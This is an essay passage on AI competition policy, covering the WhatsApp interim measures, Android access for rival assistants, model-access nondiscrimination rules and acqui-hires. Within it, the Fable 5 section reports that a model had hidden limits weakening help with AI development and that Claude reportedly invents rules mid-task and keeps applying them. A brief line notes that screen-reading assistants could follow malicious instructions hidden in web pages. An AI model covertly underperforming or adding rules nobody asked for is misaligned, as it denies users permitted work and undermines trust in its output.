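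The National Law Review describes rules that require interoperability, data sharing and equal treatment, with a monitor to check compliance. They are to last six years. Judge Brinkema thought the rules could "effectively pry open to competition" the markets that Google had monopolized. She also wrote that "lack of trust alone" could not justify a breakup.

Critics have specific reasons to doubt the rules, which leave Google with the customers, data and scale that it gained partly by breaking the law. The rules also have to control software that Google can change at any time. Suppose Google's ad server began to process competitors' bids 50 milliseconds later than its own, so that 2% of them missed the auction. The competitors would steadily lose sales, and no publisher would notice. A monitor with complete auction records could find the delay in an afternoon, but one who received quarterly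 summaries from Google probably never would. The final judgment will determine what the monitor can see, so the two sides' competing drafts matter a great deal.

### Meta and the WhatsApp ban

WhatsApp's business interface lets companies connect their own software to the messaging app, so that an airline, for example, can answer a passenger's question there. Developers of AI assistants used it too. About 50 million people were using ChatGPT through WhatsApp, according to OpenAI figures cited in *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures in EU's Competition Law* (Kirkwood, 2026).

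On October 15, 2025, Meta banned general-purpose AI assistants from the WhatsApp interface. The ban applied to new providers immediately and to existing ones from January 15, 2026 (PPC Land, *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants*, 2026). Airlines could still use AI to help their customers, but Meta AI would be the only general assistant on WhatsApp. OpenAI and Microsoft said they would withdraw theirs.

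Italy's competition authority opened proceedings in November and imposed interim measures, temporary orders that apply during an investigation. The companies behind two small assistants, Luzia and Zapia, complained to Brazil's authority, CADE, which suspended the ban there in January. The European Commission opened a case on December 4 and told Meta on February 9 that it intended to impose interim measures.

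Meta then replaced the ban with a fee. It readmitted competing assistants in most of Europe and in Brazil from March 11, after charging for them in Italy since February. eWeek's *Meta Opens WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots in Europe* puts the fee at €0.0490 to €0.1323 per message, depending on the country. At ten replies a day, one user would have cost an assistant's developer about €15 to €40 a month. A standard subscription to a leading assistant costs about €20 a month, and most people use the free versions. Marvin von Hagen, who runs the company behind the assistant Poke, said the fee made it as impossible to operate on WhatsApp as the ban had. Meta did not have to recover such a fee from Meta AI's users, so this was a price squeeze with a retail price of zero.

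The Commission concluded in April that the fee had the same effect in practice as the ban. The tribunal of CADE, Brazil's competition authority, reached the same conclusion that month and ruled that assistants had to get access without extra charges, as before. Meta argued that the Brazilian order banned exclusion but not charging, and that its fee was commercially reasonable. The first argument had some force, because CADE's original measure concerned access and did not specify a price.

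Later orders closed that gap. The Turkish Competition Authority's *It was Decided to Initiate an Investigation and Impose an Interim Measure* (2026) reports a May 14 decision that Meta must not complicate access in practice or economically. The European Commission's order of June 9 went further and set the terms. According to *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), Meta has five working days to restore the conditions that applied before October 15, 2025, which included free access. Meta had already stopped charging in Europe on May 13. Hancock's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots* reports that it had offered competitors one free month, and the order requires free access to continue beyond that.

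The Commission can impose much larger penalties than CADE. CADE's fine is 250,000 reais a day, so six months of disobedience would cost Meta roughly $8 million. The Commission can charge up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay, or about $27 million a day based on Meta's 2025 revenue of about $200 billion. It can also impose a fine of up to 10% of a year's turnover. Meta's *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026), updated on October 15, lists free access in the European countries and, from that day, in Türkiye. Meta still charges for access in Brazil, six months after the tribunal's ruling. It still bans competing assistants everywhere else, because it admits them only where the law requires it.

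Meta defended its policy by telling the Brazilian authority that chatbots could overload WhatsApp's systems. It also said the Commission was wrong to regard the business interface as a key route to users. According to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission rejected both arguments in the full text of its decision. Meta is probably right that ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users elsewhere, could do without WhatsApp, but assistants built around messaging had much more to lose.

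Meta's best argument against the June order concerns price. It called the order "regulatory over-reach subsidised by the many European companies that pay", as The Irish Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI agents* (2026) reports. The complaint grew stronger on October 1, when Meta began charging all businesses again for replies to customers. In Europe an airline now pays to answer a question on WhatsApp, while OpenAI does not. The Commission can answer that OpenAI should be compared with Meta AI, which competes with ChatGPT, rather than with an airline, which does not. A fee covering only the cost of carrying the messages would treat everyone more evenly, but the Commission would have to work out that cost, and it chose a standard it could check immediately.

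Slaughter and May, the law firm advising Meta, says the company appealed to the EU's General Court in August 2026. The order lasts until the Commission's ongoing main investigation ends or until June 2029. Ribera promised to use interim measures again in similar cases (*Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, 2026).

The Commission had used interim measures only once before under its current rules, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019. It took six months to go from opening proceedings against Meta to issuing an order, while a full investigation usually takes years. Even so, for about four months in most of Europe, Meta's ban and then its fee kept competing assistants off WhatsApp or made them pay heavily to be there.

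### Opening Android to other assistants

The WhatsApp order could take effect within days because Meta had only to restore an arrangement that had already worked. The Commission's Android decision, made under the Digital Markets Act, instead requires Google to build something new so that other companies' AI assistants have the same access to Android phones as Gemini. The Commission thought Gemini was "uniquely placed to become the leading AI offering on mobile devices", according to *Reaching tipping point*, an analysis by the law firm Hausfeld.

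The Commission proposed draft measures in April 2026 and adopted the final ones on July 16. The Hacker News' *E.U. Orders Google to Open Android Mic, Camera and Screen* (2026) describes how the measures divide 11 operating system features into two groups. Six are open to any app, including starting an assistant by voice while the screen is off, running it in the background, and letting it use the microphone, camera and screen contents continuously, with the user's consent. Google may require certification for the other five, which include operating other apps by imitating taps and typing, drafting emails in Gmail, reading and sending text messages, and placing phone calls.

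AT&T once used a protective device to make competing telephones expensive, and the Commission tried to prevent Google from using a similar tactic against assistants. Independent bodies will certify assistants free of charge, and Google may not add conditions or revoke a certificate. But Google decides which bodies may certify and can withdraw their approval. Its terms for these bodies must be reasonable and nondiscriminatory, and it must clear any changes to them with the Commission two months in advance. If Google approved few certifiers or approved them slowly, assistants could face long waits even if Google refused no one.

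Siddiqui (2026), in *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features*, reports Google's warning that giving outside apps such deep access will bypass safety protections and could lead to a security disaster. The concern is reasonable because an assistant that reads the screen and types into other apps could follow malicious instructions hidden in a web page, and a dishonest developer could record its users. Certification deals with the first danger better than the second, because continuous access to the microphone and camera is one of the six features it does not cover. Google can ask the Commission to add a feature to the restricted list, but must show good cause.

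Google has until August 1, 2027, to deliver most of the changes, and another year to let several assistants detect their wake words at the same time. The Commission opened this proceeding in January 2026, so by the first deadline Gemini will have had about 18 more months on Android without equal competition. If Google misses a deadline or delivers features that work badly, the Commission must open a separate case before it can fine the company.

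### A rule for access to AI models

Ramzanali and Rajan's draft statute would forbid an AI developer from discriminating unjustly among similar customers. An inspector would need a more specific standard. The table gives one possible version for a developer that sells both access to its models and applications built on them.

| Subject | Rule | Inspector's test |
|---|---|---|
| Price | The developer's application must cover its costs if it pays the model's published price | Bill a month of the application's actual usage at that price |
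| Speed | Customers on the same service level get the same response times and failure rates as the developer's application | Compare server records, and send identical requests through ordinary accounts |
| Version | Any model that a paid application uses is on sale to others the same day | Compare the model files running on the servers |
| Cut-off | The developer may not refuse a customer for competing with it, and must give notice and written reasons | Compare how often competitors and other customers lose access |

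Applications usually charge a flat subscription, while developers sell model access by the amount used, so the inspector has to convert one into the other to compare prices. Suppose a coding assistant charges $100 a month, its average subscriber's usage would cost $130 at the model's published price, and its other costs are $10. It fails the test by $40. The inspector should use the average for all subscribers, because light users normally help pay for heavy ones. The inspector should also use the discount available to a start-up, because a discount that only the developer's own application is big enough to earn would hide the squeeze.

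This test should apply only to a developer whose model is hard for customers to replace. In the earlier example, a rival that could buy an equally good model elsewhere for $7 would make $1 profit per user, and the squeeze would fail. Without that limit, the test would stop a new developer from selling an application at a loss to win its first customers.

An inspector needs a lot of data to detect small differences between how a developer serves its own application and how it serves outside customers. Suppose 1% of the application's requests fail, compared with 2% of outside customers' requests. In a sample of 200 of each, the inspector would expect two failures against four, which could easily be chance. With 10,000 of each, the inspector would expect 100 against 200, and chance would rarely produce a gap much above 35. The test requests have to come from accounts that look like ordinary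 customers. Otherwise the developer could recognize them and serve them better, much as Volkswagen's cars cut their emissions when they detected a test.

The rule also has to cover shortages of computing power. The developer would publish in advance how it will reduce service in a shortage, and would reduce service to its own applications by the same percentage as to outside customers. An inspector would then check the company's records against that plan instead of judging its explanation afterward.

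A developer could sell outsiders a compressed version of its model that is cheaper to run and slightly worse, under the same name. An inspector can catch this by comparing short codes computed from the model files, since altering a file changes its code. Models trained specially for the developer's own application are harder to regulate. If the rule exempted them, the developer could give every good model a little extra training to qualify, but if it covered them all, the developer would have less reason to improve its application.

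Even if a developer sells a new model to everyone on the same day, its own application team has a head start from working with the model for months beforehand. One fix, which has a precedent in the Microsoft judgment, is to give outside companies access once a test version has spread beyond a certain number of users. If a model is dangerous, the developer could limit early access to security testers, provided it also withheld the model from its own commercial applications.

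An inspector could look for unfair cut-offs by comparing how often competitors and other customers lose access. Suppose a developer has 10,000 business customers, 200 of which sell products that compete with its own. If 98 of the other 9,800 lose access in a year, that is 1%, so the inspector would expect about two of the competitors to lose it too. If ten do, the inspector should read all ten files, because some of those competitors may have broken a legitimate rule, for example by using stolen payment cards. The order would have to state whether training a competing model on the developer's outputs also justifies a cut-off, because otherwise the developer could cut off any competitor on suspicion of it.

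The developer also needs to be able to block an attacker immediately. It could do so without notice if it sent its evidence to an independent reviewer within a few days. The reviewer would need to decide within about a month, because a start-up that has lost access to the model may not survive a long investigation.

A panel like Microsoft's technical committee could carry out the inspections, but a court should be able to use its findings. The rule could expire after three years unless the regulator showed that customers still had no good substitute for the developer's model. A fixed term as long as the one in the Google advertising case would outlast several generations of models, and perhaps the developer's lead.

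## Whether leading AI developers act as network incumbents did

A rule against unfair cut-offs is worth enforcing only if developers are inclined to cut off their competitors. Supporters of such rules expect them to, because telephone, broadcasting and software companies did. That history suggests that a developer that gets ahead will buy or absorb companies that threaten it, cut off customers that become rivals, favor its own products, seek rules that bind its rivals, and obey orders in form only.

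An act typical of a monopolist is weak evidence that a developer is behaving like one if ordinary competitors often do the same. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a developer is acting like the old telephone monopoly. If monopolists do a certain thing 90% of the time and ordinary competitors do it 60% of the time, seeing it raises the chance only to 39%. If the rates are 60% and 10%, the chance rises to 72%. Both kinds of company often buy start-ups, but companies without market power rarely worsen a competitor's service in secret.

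### Buying companies that could become a threat

Leading technology companies have absorbed several AI start-ups without buying them. In an acqui-hire, a large company hires a start-up's leaders and best engineers and pays the start-up for a license to its technology. Google did this in July 2025 with Windsurf, a coding start-up that OpenAI had been trying to buy. According to National Law Review's *AI Acqui-Hires and Antitrust*, Google reportedly paid $2.4 billion for a nonexclusive license and hired the chief executive, a cofounder and several researchers. Microsoft had made a similar deal with Inflection, Amazon with Adept, Google with Character.AI and Meta with Scale AI.

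The structure usually lets the buyer avoid an advance review. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, companies must report large deals to the FTC and the Justice Department and wait before closing them. Goodwin explains that this duty covers purchases of voting shares, assets or interests in unincorporated businesses. Hiring people does not fit those categories, and neither does a nonexclusive license, since the start-up keeps the technology and can license it to others.

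Section 7 of the Clayton Act can still apply to a deal that the companies did not have to report. David Wong argued in the Yale Law Journal that a start-up's key staff may be an "asset" under that section. But employees can resign, and treating a job offer as an acquisition could make it harder for engineers to change jobs. Wong's argument works better for a deal like Windsurf's, in which one payment of billions of dollars accompanied the departure of the chief executive, a cofounder and several researchers, because companies do not receive such payments when ordinary employees leave.

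In January 2026 Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, said the agency was examining whether some companies had designed these deals to avoid notification. He also said companies had turned to them partly because the previous administration was hostile to ordinary acquisitions. As of July, American agencies had not taken action against any of the deals.

The clearest case of a leader absorbing a possible threat involves a supplier, Nvidia, and Groq, which competes with it in chips for running trained models. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its founder and other executives in a deal reportedly worth $17 billion to $20 billion. The Justice Department has reportedly asked Nvidia for information, according to National Law Review's *Nvidia-Groq AI Deal*. Nvidia has also agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Bologa points out that the EU normally reviews a merger only if at least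 two of the companies each have more than €250 million in EU revenue. Hugging Face's worldwide revenue is about $150 million, too low to trigger a review under that rule despite the high purchase price.

The largest purchase by a frontier developer fits the prediction badly because the buyer, SpaceX, was behind in AI coding and wanted to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. SpaceX announced in April 2026 that it could either buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay $10 billion to work with it, according to the Associated Press' *SpaceX buys AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (2026). It chose to buy in June and completed the deal on August 14. The Decoder's *SpaceX bets $60 billion on Cursor to catch OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) adds that growing competition from OpenAI and Anthropic, which also supplied Cursor's models, probably made a sale more attractive. If so, pressure from the leaders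 contributed to Cursor's loss of independence, even though neither bought it.

Buying a start-up also doesn't necessarily suppress it. Questcor bought a competing drug and left it undeveloped, but Windsurf's product survived Google's deal because Cognition, another coding start-up, bought the rest of the company within days. OpenAI has bought coding, personal finance and health companies that add to what it can sell. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded, was the biggest threat to OpenAI's sales to businesses, but OpenAI never absorbed it. Google and Amazon bought stakes in Anthropic, but Anthropic needed their money and computing power to grow.

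### Cutting off customers that become rivals

Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers from using its services "to build a competing product or service", including competing AI models, without its approval. Read literally, this would let Anthropic disconnect any coding tool that competes with Claude Code, and perhaps many legal and financial tools too. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) argues that Google and OpenAI have similar policies, but the passages it quotes are narrower and don't mention competing applications. Google forbids customers from developing competing models with its services, and OpenAI forbids using its models' output to do so.

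Anthropic uses the same clause in its contract for schools, which are unlikely to build a rival to Claude. This suggests the wording is standard and not aimed at particular competitors. An unenforced clause can still discourage customers, since they cannot know when Anthropic might start enforcing it.

There are four well-known cases in which a developer cut off another company or announced that it would.

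| Date | Developer and customer | Apparent reason | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Anthropic and Windsurf | OpenAI was expected to buy Windsurf | The sale to OpenAI fell through |
| August 2025 | Anthropic and OpenAI | OpenAI's staff used Claude before the launch of GPT-5 | Anthropic promised access for safety tests |
| January 2026 | Anthropic and xAI | xAI used Claude, through Cursor, to help develop its own AI | xAI planned to build more of its own tools |
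| August 2026 | OpenAI and Cursor | OpenAI did not trust Elon Musk's companies | OpenAI reversed its decision in December |

In each case, the customer either trained competing models or had a new or expected owner that did. Anthropic did not cut off Cursor or GitHub Copilot when it cut off Windsurf, as the newsletter *AI Roundup 121* noted at the time, although both competed with Claude Code. Cursor, the more important rival, increased its annualized revenue from $2 billion in February 2026 to $3 billion at the end of April while depending mainly on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. This counts heavily against the prediction, at least for companies that only make applications.

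A developer has a legitimate reason to refuse service to another developer, because the other could train its own model on the answers. Musk admitted under oath in 2026 that xAI had done this with OpenAI's models. But this risk does not explain every refusal. OpenAI said it had used Claude only for comparison and safety testing, which it called standard in the industry, and that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's models. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs. Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to keep some access open for those purposes. Anthropic cut off Windsurf before it had been sold, so Anthropic was acting on what OpenAI might do later.

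When xAI lost access to Claude, a cofounder told staff that they would "take a hit on productivity" but would have to develop their own coding products and models, according to Storyboard18's *Anthropic blocks xAI from using Claude, deepening rivalry in the AI race*. xAI's position was closer to Western Union's after it lost the telephone patents than to that of AT&T's competitors without a local line, except that xAI could still make its own substitute.

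### OpenAI and Cursor

OpenAI gave SpaceX notice of cancellation on August 28, two weeks after the Cursor purchase closed. Its contract let it cancel for a limited time after Cursor changed owners. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would follow its terms, citing xAI's conduct and an earlier broken contract with Twitter, which Musk also owned. It set a shutoff date of November 12, the latest its contract allowed, and said it would not supply new models in the meantime.

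Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure for our business." He also said OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's traffic, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Cursor's users could still have reached OpenAI's models through their own accounts or through cloud providers such as Microsoft Azure. AT&T's competitors had no comparable way to reach AT&T's customers.

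OpenAI extended the deadline on the day it arrived and reached a new agreement on December 2. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the agreement includes stronger protections on how SpaceX may use OpenAI's models and their outputs. Cursor, by then called Grok Build, got access to the whole GPT-6 family, including the Astra models that OpenAI had planned to withhold. Constantin's *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (2026) notes that the agreement followed a year of court battles between Musk and OpenAI.

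The reversal is the best single piece of evidence against the prediction. OpenAI kept selling despite a personal feud with the new owner, direct competition in coding, and a contract that let it leave. One explanation is that the new protections solved the problem OpenAI had complained about. Another is that a cut-off would have lost OpenAI sales while barely hurting a customer that got 95% of its traffic elsewhere. The companies did not publish the financial terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether SpaceX had to pay more to keep its access.

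Anthropic was friendlier from the start. Its cofounder Tom Brown said in August that it would increase the computing power behind Claude in Cursor, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026). Anthropic had blocked xAI only seven months earlier, but it had since become a customer of SpaceX, which rents computing power to both Anthropic and Google, according to Bloomberg's *Elon Musk's SpaceX gears up to take on rivals OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). A developer that mistreats a supplier may lose something it needs, whereas AT&T had much less to fear from a small telephone company.

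### Favoring their own products

The evidence that developers favor their own products is stronger. From April 5, 2026, Claude subscriptions stopped covering outside tools such as OpenClaw, an open-source agent. A subscriber could keep using Claude Code for a flat monthly fee but had to pay extra, based on usage, to do the same work in OpenClaw.

Anthropic said it lacked the capacity to serve such heavy use at a flat price. That is plausible, because agents that run all day use far more computing than the average subscriber. Anthropic gave subscribers a credit worth a month's fee, and its engineer Boris Cherny contributed code that made OpenClaw cheaper to run. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, accused Anthropic of copying his popular features before shutting out open-source tools, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers*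 (2026). Steinberger works for OpenAI, so he has an interest in the dispute.

Anthropic also asked the design companies Figma and Canva to be partners weeks before it released Claude Design. It then expanded the product until it competed directly with theirs, according to a report in The Information that The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap* summarizes. Figma left the partnership, and Anthropic's chief product officer left Figma's board. Anthropic may have treated its partners unfairly, or the product may have grown faster than planned. Either way, customers got another design tool, and Anthropic did not stop Figma from selling its own.

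The most serious case is Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026 with hidden limits that weakened the model's help with developing frontier AI models. Users found the limits only because they noticed something odd in the results. Economists would call this sabotage if Anthropic did it to hurt competitors.

Anthropic withdrew the hidden limits on June 10, two days after introducing them, according to Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026). It apologized but kept a visible version of the limits. When a request triggers them, Anthropic now openly sends it to a weaker model or tells the customer why it refused. Anthropic said the limits were meant to keep foreign adversaries from overtaking the United States in AI, according to Mint's *Anthropic apologises for hidden safeguards in Mythos-based Fable 5 model*. That aim could justify limits but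 not hiding them, particularly from American researchers whom Anthropic had no reason to suspect.

Under Ramzanali and Rajan's "serial monopoly" argument, a developer will tighten access just after it releases the best model. Fable 5 fits this pattern, since Anthropic said it outperformed OpenAI's and Google's models on a variety of tests. The quick retreat fits less well. AT&T kept its unnecessary protective device for years, while Anthropic dropped the secrecy in two days under public criticism. Subtler interference could last longer because nobody would notice it. In November, users again complained that Claude obstructed long machine-learning projects. Anthropic denied any deliberate interference and said Claude sometimes invents rules for itself during a long task and keeps applying them after they stop being useful. Outsiders cannot easily check that explanation, which is a reason to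 have an inspector.

SpaceX has so far passed up a chance to favor its own model. Ramzanali and Wheeler warned in May that Cursor and xAI would have an incentive to favor each other under the same owner. But according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026), SpaceX kept Anthropic's and Google's models available when it renamed Cursor on November 30, and Truell promised to keep expanding the choice. Three and a half months is a short test. SpaceX could still steer customers toward Grok through default settings or prices, and offering only Grok would have lost it many of the customers it had just acquired.

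### Google and the search business

Arrow's replacement effect predicts that Google would be slow to adopt AI answers, because they threaten the search advertising that produces most of its profit. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and OpenAI turned it into a mass-market product five years later. Chan and colleagues describe the "code red" that followed at Google. Google released its Bard chatbot in 2023, put AI-written summaries above its American search results in 2024, and opened a chat version of search to all American users in 2025.

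An example shows why Google would risk a business that was still doing well. Suppose it earns $30 in advertising from every thousand searches. With AI answers, people click on fewer ads, so it earns $24 and spends $2 producing the answers, leaving $22. If its users have nowhere else to go, Google should keep the old results. If chatbots would otherwise take more than about 27% of its searches, Google does better by adding the answers, assuming they persuade those users to stay.

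Google's choice therefore suggests that it took the threat seriously, as a company under competitive pressure would. RCA could delay FM radio through the government, but Google had no way to delay ChatGPT, which anyone could open in a browser. Google's behavior resembles Microsoft's more than that of the incumbents that suppressed new technologies. Both companies were slow to see a new product's importance and then used an older product to catch up.

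Google has since put Gemini into Gmail, Maps and YouTube as well as search. Adding a useful feature to a popular product is normal competition, but it is also self-preferencing that OpenAI cannot match. In December 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether Google had imposed unfair terms on publishers and video makers whose work it uses in AI answers. Publishers that depend on Google for visitors cannot easily refuse such terms. Google's power over publishers, like Meta's over assistants on WhatsApp, comes from a market it led before chatbots existed.

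### Seeking rules that bind rivals

AT&T accepted regulation in exchange for protection from competition, and some AI developers have also asked for regulation. Anthropic opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025 and asked Congress for federal transparency standards. In June 2026 it sent the Senate Banking Committee a letter accusing the Chinese company Alibaba of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities. The letter was part of a campaign to close loopholes that let companies in restricted countries use Claude, and closing them would hurt a competitor.

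Anthropic may simply believe its own warnings. The laws it has supported also place a burden on Anthropic that most smaller companies are exempt from. Other developers have lobbied in the opposite direction. OpenAI asked for an operating license in 2023 and rejected the idea two years later, which is hard to reconcile with a steady plan to keep out newcomers. The later request for an antitrust waiver looks more like AT&T's bargain, but the leading developers disagreed about whether they needed one.

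AT&T's strategy mattered because it worked, but no AI developer has obtained a law that limits entry into its market. The prediction will remain open until Congress passes a frontier AI law and its effect on smaller developers becomes clear.

### Obeying in form only

Governments have given developers few orders about how to sell their models, so there is little evidence of how they comply. Meta replaced its ban on rival assistants in WhatsApp with a fee that had the same effect. This is as clear a case of complying in form only as AT&T's protective device. But Meta was acting as the owner of a messaging network, and its AI assistant was far behind the leaders.

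Anthropic did the opposite when the Commerce Department ordered it, on June 12, 2026, to deny foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5, which it had given only to selected organizations. The government apparently believed that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably identify foreign users, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone, according to Hindustan Times' *Supply chain risk to 'jailbreak' fears*. A cynical reading is that this made American customers feel the effects of an order that Anthropic considered disproportionate. Still, the response to one security order is weak evidence of how a developer would obey a duty to serve its competitors.

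| Prediction | Verdict in December 2026 | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Buy or absorb threats | Holds for hiring teams, but not for suppressing products | A leader buys a competing model developer or shelves a start-up's product |
| Cut off customers that become rivals | Holds for customers tied to other model developers, fails for independent applications | Anthropic disconnects a coding or legal tool only because it competes |
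| Favor their own products | Holds, most clearly where the company owns an older platform | Outside customers get the same terms through a long shortage of computing power |
| Seek rules that bind rivals | Cannot yet be judged | Congress adopts or rejects a license that smaller developers would also need |
| Obey in form only | Holds for Meta's messaging network, cannot yet be judged for models | A regulator orders a developer to sell access to its models |

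### How far the comparison works

AT&T was usually the only telephone company in town, but a software company can choose among several AI developers. Ferguson called their competition "pretty ferocious" and said he worried more about chips, energy and construction, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). Brookings regards the market as an oligopoly but doubts that a refusal to sell would work while other models are about as good. The danger is greater if the three leaders all exclude the same kind of customer, which they could do without an agreement because each has its own reason to protect its coding and office tools.

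Customers can leave an AI developer more easily than they could leave a telephone company, because no physical network ties them to it. But a business that has tested one model thoroughly, trained its staff on it and connected it to private records will still find it expensive to switch. Developers also depend on data centers and power lines, which are much more like the old networks. The owners of this infrastructure have so far rented it to competing developers, partly because they earn a lot by doing so.

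People's use of several models is weaker protection than Chan and colleagues suggest, since by the figure they cite, only one in five AI users has more than one app. Professional programmers, who can choose among models inside a single tool, are probably much harder to lock in than people who have talked to the same chatbot for two years. Predictions based on consumer networks may therefore be more accurate for ChatGPT than for Anthropic's business sales.

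It is also unclear which company corresponds to the incumbent. Google is the incumbent in search but was a latecomer in chatbots. OpenAI leads in chatbots but lost its lead in business sales. SpaceX supplies computing to Anthropic, buys models from it and competes with it. If OpenAI resembles Netscape, as Chan and colleagues suggest, a remedy that weakened it would be like regulating Netscape in 1995. But if people come to rely on ChatGPT to reach other businesses, OpenAI could become the incumbent that the next newcomer has to overcome.

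AT&T used its military importance to avoid a breakup in 1956, and AI developers may eventually receive the same protection. So far, their importance has also exposed them to sudden orders. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the June directive as a policy reversal, and Brookings noted in March that the Defense Department was considering dropping Anthropic as its preferred AI supplier. A company that depends on one administration's goodwill cannot count on its strategic value as AT&T did, although that dependence could also lead officials to protect a developer they like.

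### Why famous cases are a poor guide to the odds

People who cite AT&T or RCA are estimating the odds for one company from what happened to a group of similar companies. The estimate depends on which group they choose, which philosophers call the reference class problem. For example, a 60-year-old marathon runner who smokes has one life expectancy as a runner and another as a smoker, and the statistics don't determine which group to use.

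OpenAI could belong with American communications monopolies, whose dominance lasted for decades, or equally with early leaders in consumer software, such as MySpace and Netscape, which fell within a few years. Too few companies closely resemble OpenAI to estimate how long its dominance might last, and a sample of all leading companies would consist mostly of firms that have little to do with AI.

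Wu and Barnett both rely on memorable cases, which can make suppression look more common than it is. Suppose 200 dominant companies each faced an important new technology and 20 of them suppressed it, a rate of 10%. If historians wrote about 10 of the suppressions, because they make good stories, and only 4 of the other 180 cases, their readers would find suppression in 10 of 14 cases, or 71%.

Even a fair sample would be too small. If four of five randomly chosen incumbents had suppressed a new technology, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. The three best-known cases also provide less information than three unrelated ones would, because they involve closely connected American companies. AT&T grew out of Bell's victory over Western Union, later bought control of Western Union, and helped set up RCA's early patent arrangements.

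It is better to choose the group by mechanism. Companies that control an input their rivals cannot replace, and that also compete with those rivals, have a reason to exclude them in any industry. Meta and Google belong in that group because of WhatsApp and Android, and both kept rival assistants at a disadvantage until regulators intervened. OpenAI's dealings with Cursor do not fit the mechanism, and OpenAI restored full access without being ordered to. The 2025 and 2026 cases are consistent with the mechanism, but they also have a selection problem. They are known because a customer complained or a regulator opened a case, and nobody has counted the thousands of businesses that bought access to a competitor's model and had no trouble.
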